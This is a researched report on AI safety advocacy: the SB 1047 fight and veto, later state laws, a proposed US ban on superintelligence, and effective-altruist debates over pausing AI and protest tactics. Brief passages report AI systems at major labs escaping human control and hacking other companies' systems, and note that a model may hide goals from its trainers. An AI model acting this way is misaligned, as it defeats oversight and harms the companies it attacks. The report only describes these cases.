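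In August, the California Chamber of Commerce published a poll of 1,005 likely voters that found 28% in favour of the bill and 46% against. According to *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents read that the bill could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that some people thought companies would leave California. The question included no argument in favour. Wiener told The American Prospect that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber said it had taken the wording from the bill, but a small startup was very unlikely to spend enough on one model to be covered.

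The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, found 59% support for the bill in July, 65% in early August and 70% at the end of August. After critics objected to its earlier wording, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Ball that explained why supporters thought the bill necessary and also said that it might harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62% of 1,018 likely voters were in favour and 25% against. Among Republicans, 53% were in favour.

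The joint poll is the best evidence because an opponent helped write it. It suggests that Californians liked the bill, but by a smaller margin than the sponsors claimed. When pollsters told respondents who stood on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. Many respondents had probably never thought about the bill before, which would help explain why the wording mattered so much. The sponsors still used the 77% figure from May in their statement on the veto.

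### The case against the bill

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and argued for federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws". Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, replied that Congress had shown no willingness to act and could override California if it ever did, according to Digital Trends' *Former OpenAI researchers call out company regulatory hypocrisy*. Under the bill's own terms, federal law would take precedence.

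Developers of open-source AI objected more specifically that they cannot recall a model or control its use after release. They publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. The AI Alliance, an industry group, called the bill's requirements "technically infeasible" in a statement that appears in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, argued in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source development.

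The final text does not support the worst of these fears, since it required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that copies other people had cheaply modified would not cause a critical harm, which is hard to promise when anyone can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. This would have been a problem only for companies that gave away models costing more than $100 million to train. The American Prospect reported that no known model had cost that much when the bill passed. Meta was an obvious candidate to make one, however.

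Investors ran much of the campaign against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, hired a lobbyist close to Newsom. So did Y Combinator, which funds startups and had never formally lobbied in California before. Both said they were defending small companies, though both had stakes in OpenAI. Founders, investors and engineers signed an open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. Some opponents attacked the funding of the bill's supporters. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* called concern about existential risk an "extreme ideology". It named the ideology's donors as Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the FTX cryptocurrency exchange and had been convicted of fraud.

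On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against it the next day. The American Prospect calculated that three of the eight, who represent parts of Silicon Valley, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and other software companies. The total includes donations from the companies' employees, many of whom would also be constituents of the three members, so the money alone does not explain the members' position.

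### The August amendments

Wiener had meanwhile agreed to weaken the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows that the legislature amended it on 19 and 22 August. Developers would now have to show "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amendments also removed perjury charges for false statements to the state and replaced a planned regulatory division with a smaller board.

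Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* finds that opponents made false claims about the bill's safety standard, its perjury and kill switch provisions, and which developers it covered, and that legislators amended the text partly to calm the fears those claims caused. Other amendments fixed real faults. The May version let someone alter another developer's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it, so legislators set a $10 million fine-tuning threshold at which liability passed to the new developer.

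Anthropic had asked for many of the changes, but AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* reported that only 23% of voters wanted a less strict bill. After the amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but stopped short of endorsing it. Elon Musk endorsed the bill days after talking to Hendrycks, who advised Musk's company xAI on safety. The bill would also have covered xAI. OpenAI remained opposed. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

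### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought the state might well have to act without Congress. But he objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous.

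Newsom's objection has some merit, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. A state agency could have updated the bill's computing threshold every year, but the bill fixed the $100 million minimum except for inflation, so the agency could not have extended the rules to cheaper models. Astral Codex Ten replied that nobody on either side had been asking for stricter rules on small models. Newsom's objection was a reason to widen the bill, while its opponents had mostly complained that it would burden small developers.

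He also wanted regulation to depend on how people used a system. SB 1047, he wrote, applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. This objection fits the bill poorly, because the same general model might draft emails for one customer and help another design a weapon, and, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a terrorist would not comply with California's rules on use. The objection is sensible for many other AI laws, since a chatbot that drafts emails needs less scrutiny than one that decides who gets a loan.

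Newsom's last complaint was that the bill was not based on evidence about where AI systems were heading, and he pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was still developing. Wiener called this "patently absurd" because leading researchers had helped craft the bill, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. This appeal to authority was a weak answer. He could have said that the bill already told developers to consider the institute's guidance and would have made them test their models and keep the results, which is the sort of evidence Newsom wanted.

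Wiener also complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was time to amend the bill. Many supporters did not believe the stated reasons. Astral Codex Ten, relying largely on anonymous sources among them, suspected that Newsom had been influenced by Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall vote and had apparently lobbied against the bill. The evidence is circumstantial. The blog's broader explanation was that the bill's opponents had spent decades building political influence, while AI safety had barely existed as a political movement.

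### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The 2024 coalition clearly influenced the law. Wiener wrote it, and two of the original sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, backed it along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. They made large concessions to get it, since SB 53 does not require audits or a shutdown capability, or forbid companies to release dangerous models.

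The provisions that survived were largely ones that Ball, a critic of the bill, could accept. On a Lawfare podcast after the veto, he had called transparency about safety plans "a good idea in general for the industry".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

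SB 1047 contained both the 72-hour deadline and the annual audit. The resemblance suggests that legislators elsewhere drew on the bill, but it is weaker evidence of influence than the author and sponsors SB 53 shares with SB 1047, because European data protection law also uses a 72-hour deadline and outside audits are common in other industries. None of these state laws requires a developer to ask permission before training a model, so they do little for the goals of PauseAI or MIRI.

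### The bill to ban superintelligence

A federal proposal in September 2026 came much closer to what these groups wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill later that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The act, which Congress has not passed, would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence worldwide.

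The pause is close to PauseAI's demand and the international ban is close to MIRI's, although MIRI does not want its halt to be permanent. There is no direct evidence that either group influenced the bill. The announcement from Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, names no advocacy organisation. It cites recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems, and it quotes the companies' promises to stop if they could not operate safely. Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on AI data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March. In May he called for progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence, citing warnings from American and Chinese scientists he had brought to the Capitol, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on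 Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. The campaigners may have made such a ban easier to propose, but the AI companies' accidents gave Sanders a more immediate argument.

Daniel Castro, president of a technology think tank, called the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence "a profound mistake" that would delay medical and scientific advances and keep costs high for families, in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That is a reasonable reading of Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which counts as superintelligent any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily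 modify to do so. Matching human performance is a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence.

The bill also has supporters outside the AI safety movement. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, started a petition for it, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which says that top AI scientists see a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

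## The dispute among effective altruists and rationalists over tactics

Effective altruists and rationalists were arguing about this kind of campaign before most of the ones described here began. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate about pausing AI on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. All the participants thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, as Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. But they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether one was possible and whether it would help.

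### The pause debate of 2023

Nobody defended the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for in March, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people expected the companies to need six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. David Manheim wanted a pause that lasted until governments had set up a regulator to examine frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Others wanted to delay the pause until just before AI became dangerous, because researchers would then have the most capable models to study. They wanted it to last only as long as the leading country could pause without losing its lead. Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended a total stop.

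Holly Elmore, who was already leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium and thought the movement should ask the public to support it. She argued that AI safety had relied on insiders because, until ChatGPT, most people dismissed the risk as science fiction. Polls now showed that between 51% and 61% of American adults supported a pause. In animal welfare, her former field, she had seen radical activists make it easier for moderate ones to be heard. She thought AI companies would likewise be more willing to accept outside testing if they feared an angry public.

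Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Belrose reasoned that people get complex systems right by testing them and fixing the faults they find, and that a pause would leave alignment researchers no model stronger than GPT-4 to test their ideas on. Chips would keep improving during the pause. If their performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, developers could buy 16 times as much computing for the same money after ten years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI might advance too fast for anyone to correct its mistakes. Some researchers would also move to countries with looser rules or continue their work in secret.

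Belrose was hopeful about alignment because developers can inspect and change every connection in a neural network, which no parent can do with a child's brain. Several readers answered that a model trained to please the people in charge of it might still have other goals. Researchers have since had much stronger models, and AI systems have still escaped control in the cases Sanders cited for his bill. That counts against Belrose's optimism, although Belrose could reply that trial and error works by exposing such failures early.

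The prediction about chips is weaker. Michael Dickens, an effective altruist, replied in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips and so slow their improvement. He also cited a report on other industries that had found no sudden leap of the kind people feared.

Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. But he thought that without AI, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a century, so he was open only to short, carefully aimed pauses. Matthew Barnett doubted that a pause would stay short, because some supposedly temporary bans on genetic engineering had become permanent.

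### Public pressure and polarisation

In spring 2024 Joseph Miller, who now leads PauseAI UK, urged forum readers to join the protests of 13 May. He argued that protesting needed no new ideas and nobody's permission, and that most people would not feel they were giving anything up, because the technology the protesters opposed did not exist yet. He expected a public outcry once AI began to take jobs, and wanted a small organisation ready to build on it. His model was the American sugar industry, citing a politician whose phone rang for five weeks after he made a joke at the industry's expense.

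One commenter warned Miller that he might unleash a force he could not control, arguing that environmentalists had science on their side and still badly hurt their own cause by opposing nuclear power. A supporter of the protests answered that accepting only well-informed protesters would make recruiting ten times harder, and that a pause was a simple enough goal to survive allies with other motives.

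Anton Leicht made the fullest case against Miller's plan in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, in September 2025. He expected people to join because of jobs, the environment or a dislike of technology companies, and expected those causes to take over because nobody can see the risk of extinction going down. He also thought organisers would undermine the support they already had. That year 99 senators voted down a proposal to stop states regulating AI, after populists such as Steve Bannon campaigned against it. Senators took the anger as a sign of what voters generally felt. Leicht argued that the industry could have dismissed the anger as fake if AI safety donors had paid to stir it up.

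Elmore had admitted in 2023 that polarisation was the biggest danger. Her worst fear was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents would take the other side overnight. But she thought AI would become a partisan issue whatever activists did, and that a broad coalition was the best protection. That split has not clearly happened so far. Bannon, on the right, praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Sanders, on the left, wants to ban superintelligence.

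Leicht was right that other causes would join the movement, though PauseAI invited them. Miller announced that PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, which deals mainly with present harms, would hold what he believed was the first coalition protest by different AI activist groups. He had found that most people in AI safety liked coalitions in theory but had misgivings once they met partners who did not stress extinction. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* goes further and recommends going to unions, churches and the No Kings protests.

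There is less evidence on whether loud campaigners make quieter ones lose access to politicians. A commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* complained that PauseAI had made a claim that would lead anyone with some knowledge of cybersecurity to ignore everything else it said. PauseAI's global leaders corrected the claim when the commenter raised it, but the commenter still thought donations to PauseAI US did more harm than good. However, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, three people at the British nonprofit ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred members of parliament from different parties to back AI safety measures by talking about extinction. At least in Britain, alarming language does not seem to have prevented campaigners from gaining access to politicians.

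### What research on protest has found

It is hard to tell whether protests change minds or happen where people already agree. Some economists use rainfall to separate the two explanations. Rain keeps protesters at home, so if places with unexpected rain on the day of a national protest later vote differently from dry places, the protest probably caused the difference. In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens reviewed five such studies. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work.

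The most convincing of these studies examines the rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement, on 15 April 2009. Rain that day cut the Republican vote at a later election by about one percentage point across 2,758 American counties. It did not predict how the same counties had voted in 2008, and rain on hardly any of 627 other dates showed as large an effect. The Democratic vote did not rise where it rained, which suggests that the rallies got supporters to the polls without converting opponents. Another good study found that rain on the first Earth Day, in 1970, predicted weaker support for environmental spending years later and more birth defects in the 1980s.

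The other studies are weaker. Rain did not predict how many people joined the 2017 Women's March, so the researchers used a combination of weather measures chosen by a statistical model. Dickens left a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests out of his totals because the weather in six of nine comparison periods also seemed to affect the election. A study of the 1960s found that violent protests backfired. Dickens concluded with 90% confidence that protests work in some settings, but estimates of how well they work vary widely. The Tea Party gained about 12.6 votes for each extra protester, and the Women's March gained about three.

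Gethin and Pons (2024) reported less encouraging results in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*. They used a database of nearly every protest in the United States from 2017 to 2022 to identify 14 waves, on subjects from gun control to immigration. They compared opinion, votes and legislation before and after each wave, and between places with more and less protest. The protests generated a lot of online activity but changed almost nothing else. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the killing of George Floyd, which raised support for the Democrats and led to more legislative work on race. Protests generally caused no backlash unless they turned violent.

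This is probably the better guide for PauseAI, because Gethin and Pons did not begin with famous movements. In *Initial research on social movements & protest*, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, had reported shifts of about 2–5% in opinion and voting, and mixed effects on policy. A critic replying to *Protest movements* objected that the group judged the evidence by how many studies supported a conclusion. The critic pointed out that if researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would seem to show that it works. Dickens checked the group's main claims against the weather studies and thought they held up, though he agreed that the group had overstated some of its evidence.

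These findings don't transfer easily to AI. Tea Party supporters could vote for a party, but halting AI development needs an agreement between governments, which no single electorate can deliver. The protests in these studies were also much larger than the one in May 2024, when 20 people stood outside a London ministry.

Researchers have also asked whether a radical group helps moderate ones, known as the radical flank effect. Support for climate organisations rose between polls taken just before and just after a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil, the British climate group, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund backs climate protest, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that other news from the same weeks caused the change. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* about Insulate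 Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked them, and the group itself said it had failed, but moderate groups then won real changes on home insulation. Rogers added that violence can taint a whole movement.

Leicht accepts much of this research but says that moderates benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. He argues that shared donors make that unlikely in AI safety. The questions Elmore faced after the attack on Altman's home partly support Leicht's argument.

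*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports on experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. This is reassuring for campaigners, because some critics had worried that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI does now. The post still advises campaigners not to begin with extinction when they want ordinary people to act, because concern alone does not get anyone to write to a politician.

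### A halt, or a law that can pass

Belrose had asked readers to compare the pause they wanted with the one governments would actually adopt. A campaign for a worldwide treaty might produce a pause in a few Western countries, full of loopholes, while everyone else caught up. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was more open to partial pauses. In *We're Not Ready* he found them hard to judge in general, but could imagine a good one in which the United States would forbid training runs larger than the current ones until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks. The ban would need broad support.

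Leicht objects that a movement cannot change its demands quickly enough. He wrote in 2025 that if activists had rallied around a pause at the level of GPT-4, their demand would by then have been unworkable. PauseAI made that demand in 2024. A reader of Miller's post had noticed a related problem: a limit on training does not affect the gains developers were getting by letting models compute for longer when they answer. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 1047.

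Elmore answered such complaints by saying that demonstrators only have to show what the public wants, and legislators can write the details. Dickens went further. He thought any rule strong enough to prevent extinction would cost the companies money, so a rule they liked would be too weak. He also distrusted earning influence first and speaking frankly later, because he had seen people gather influence for years and never use it. MIRI defended its bluntness on similar grounds.

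Events in California support both sides. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after amendments weakened it to win support, so moderation does not guarantee success. The narrower SB 53 became law, while no government has enacted a halt to AI development. But SB 53 does not restrict what models companies can train. Unless stronger laws follow, it offers little to people who expect extinction within ten years.

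In the comments on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one participant argued that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued without Congress, had tended to make later legislation harder to pass. The other replied that the order was useful even without later legislation, because companies forced to report dangerous results have a strong reason to reduce them. Trump has since rescinded the order.

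### Cooperation with AI companies, and who paid for advocacy

The best argument for working with the companies is that they are stronger than safety advocates. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour AI. Advocates who fight such opponents will probably lose. Transformer points out that insiders have also got the companies to set aside computing power for alignment research and helped write testing requirements into the European Union's AI Act.

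Dickens replied that advocates who let the companies choose the rules have already lost. He listed the results of cooperation. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research, and the heads of its alignment team later said they never got it. Departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in return for a seat on OpenAI's board. The board dismissed Sam Altman, but he came back and the safety-minded directors lost their seats.

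He called this weak evidence, though he was 80% confident in the conclusion. Nearly all his examples come from one company, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without its safety staff. He also didn't mention that the AI company employees who supported SB 1047 carried weight because of where they had worked, which is a point in favour of insiders.

Dickens thought the same preference for good relations had decided which advocates got funded. He wrote that Open Philanthropy liked groups that behaved "respectably" and played down extinction, and would not fund anyone who worked against the companies. As a rule of thumb, he avoided groups it had funded. He liked the Center for AI Policy, which wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI". The group needed $1.6 million for 2025 and was well short of that.

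His description is slightly oversimplified. Open Philanthropy also gave $9 million to the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction. But public campaigning got a small share of the money. Donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety nonprofits over a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One advocate estimated on the forum that US AI policy had three researchers for every person doing advocacy.

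That has begun to change. ControlAI now pays popular YouTube presenters to explain the risk. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 in total. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million to MIRI in 2026. MIRI is the bluntest group in the field, so the gift does not fit the preferences Dickens described, though it may reflect Moskovitz's own views more than those of the foundation's staff.

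### Warnings of extinction and violence

After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blamed the movement's language. She accepted that Elmore had never called for violence, but told Goldman that if prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme ...". She said anxious young followers looking for a purpose are the most vulnerable.

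Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was too easy to lump all these groups together. Some people want to destroy technology by force, and others want governments to regulate it or pause its development. He compared the second group to the Luddites, English textile workers who in his view objected only to the careless way employers introduced machines, and who turned to violence after nobody listened. He therefore advised engaging with the activists, and thought it wrong to blame an attack on the mere existence of their groups. Elmore said PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. She expected the public to find it harder to "paint [all of us] with one brush" as it learned more about AI.

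Weiss-Blatt's account fits the suspect's manifesto. But the suspect's lawyers blame an "acute mental-health crisis", and he has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and arson, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026). In the same month, someone fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note that read "no data centers". So people can turn violent over AI for more ordinary reasons, and the danger would remain even if the movement stopped mentioning extinction.

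Lubrano's distinction is sound, but it does not fully answer Weiss-Blatt, who was talking about listeners, not the groups' aims. Nobody can measure how much a warning raises the risk that one listener in a very large audience will attack someone. Campaigners who believe the warning can hardly keep quiet about it, but they can give frightened people something lawful to do, which was Valerie Sizemore's argument for Stop AI's nonviolent organising.

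### Who changed their minds

After the 2023 debate, Manheim was convinced that people disagreed almost entirely about predictions rather than values, so evidence would eventually bring them together. He had already conceded some points, and now thought a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. But values do seem to matter. Miller said in 2024 that he would accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, given the benefits, while a commenter on his post would support a pause only if the chance of doom was above one in three.

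Dickens had once been even more pessimistic about policy than about alignment research. He had also deferred to people with better social skills, who told him that talk of extinction would put everyone off. He changed his mind after seeing the polls and the wide support for SB 1047. He planned to give PauseAI US$40,000 for 2025.

Several AI company leaders also changed their position and called for a slowdown in September 2026, so it is now harder to argue that advocates who ask for one will look like cranks. The argument has largely shifted to China. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a supporter proposes an agreement with China that each side could enforce, and the opponent answers as if America would stop alone. Readers of Astral Codex Ten took the debate further. One argued that China has more reason to accept a pause now than it will in two years, because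 it is behind in chips. Another expected China to cheat eventually and feared that the American lead would have shrunk from ten years to two by the time anyone found out.
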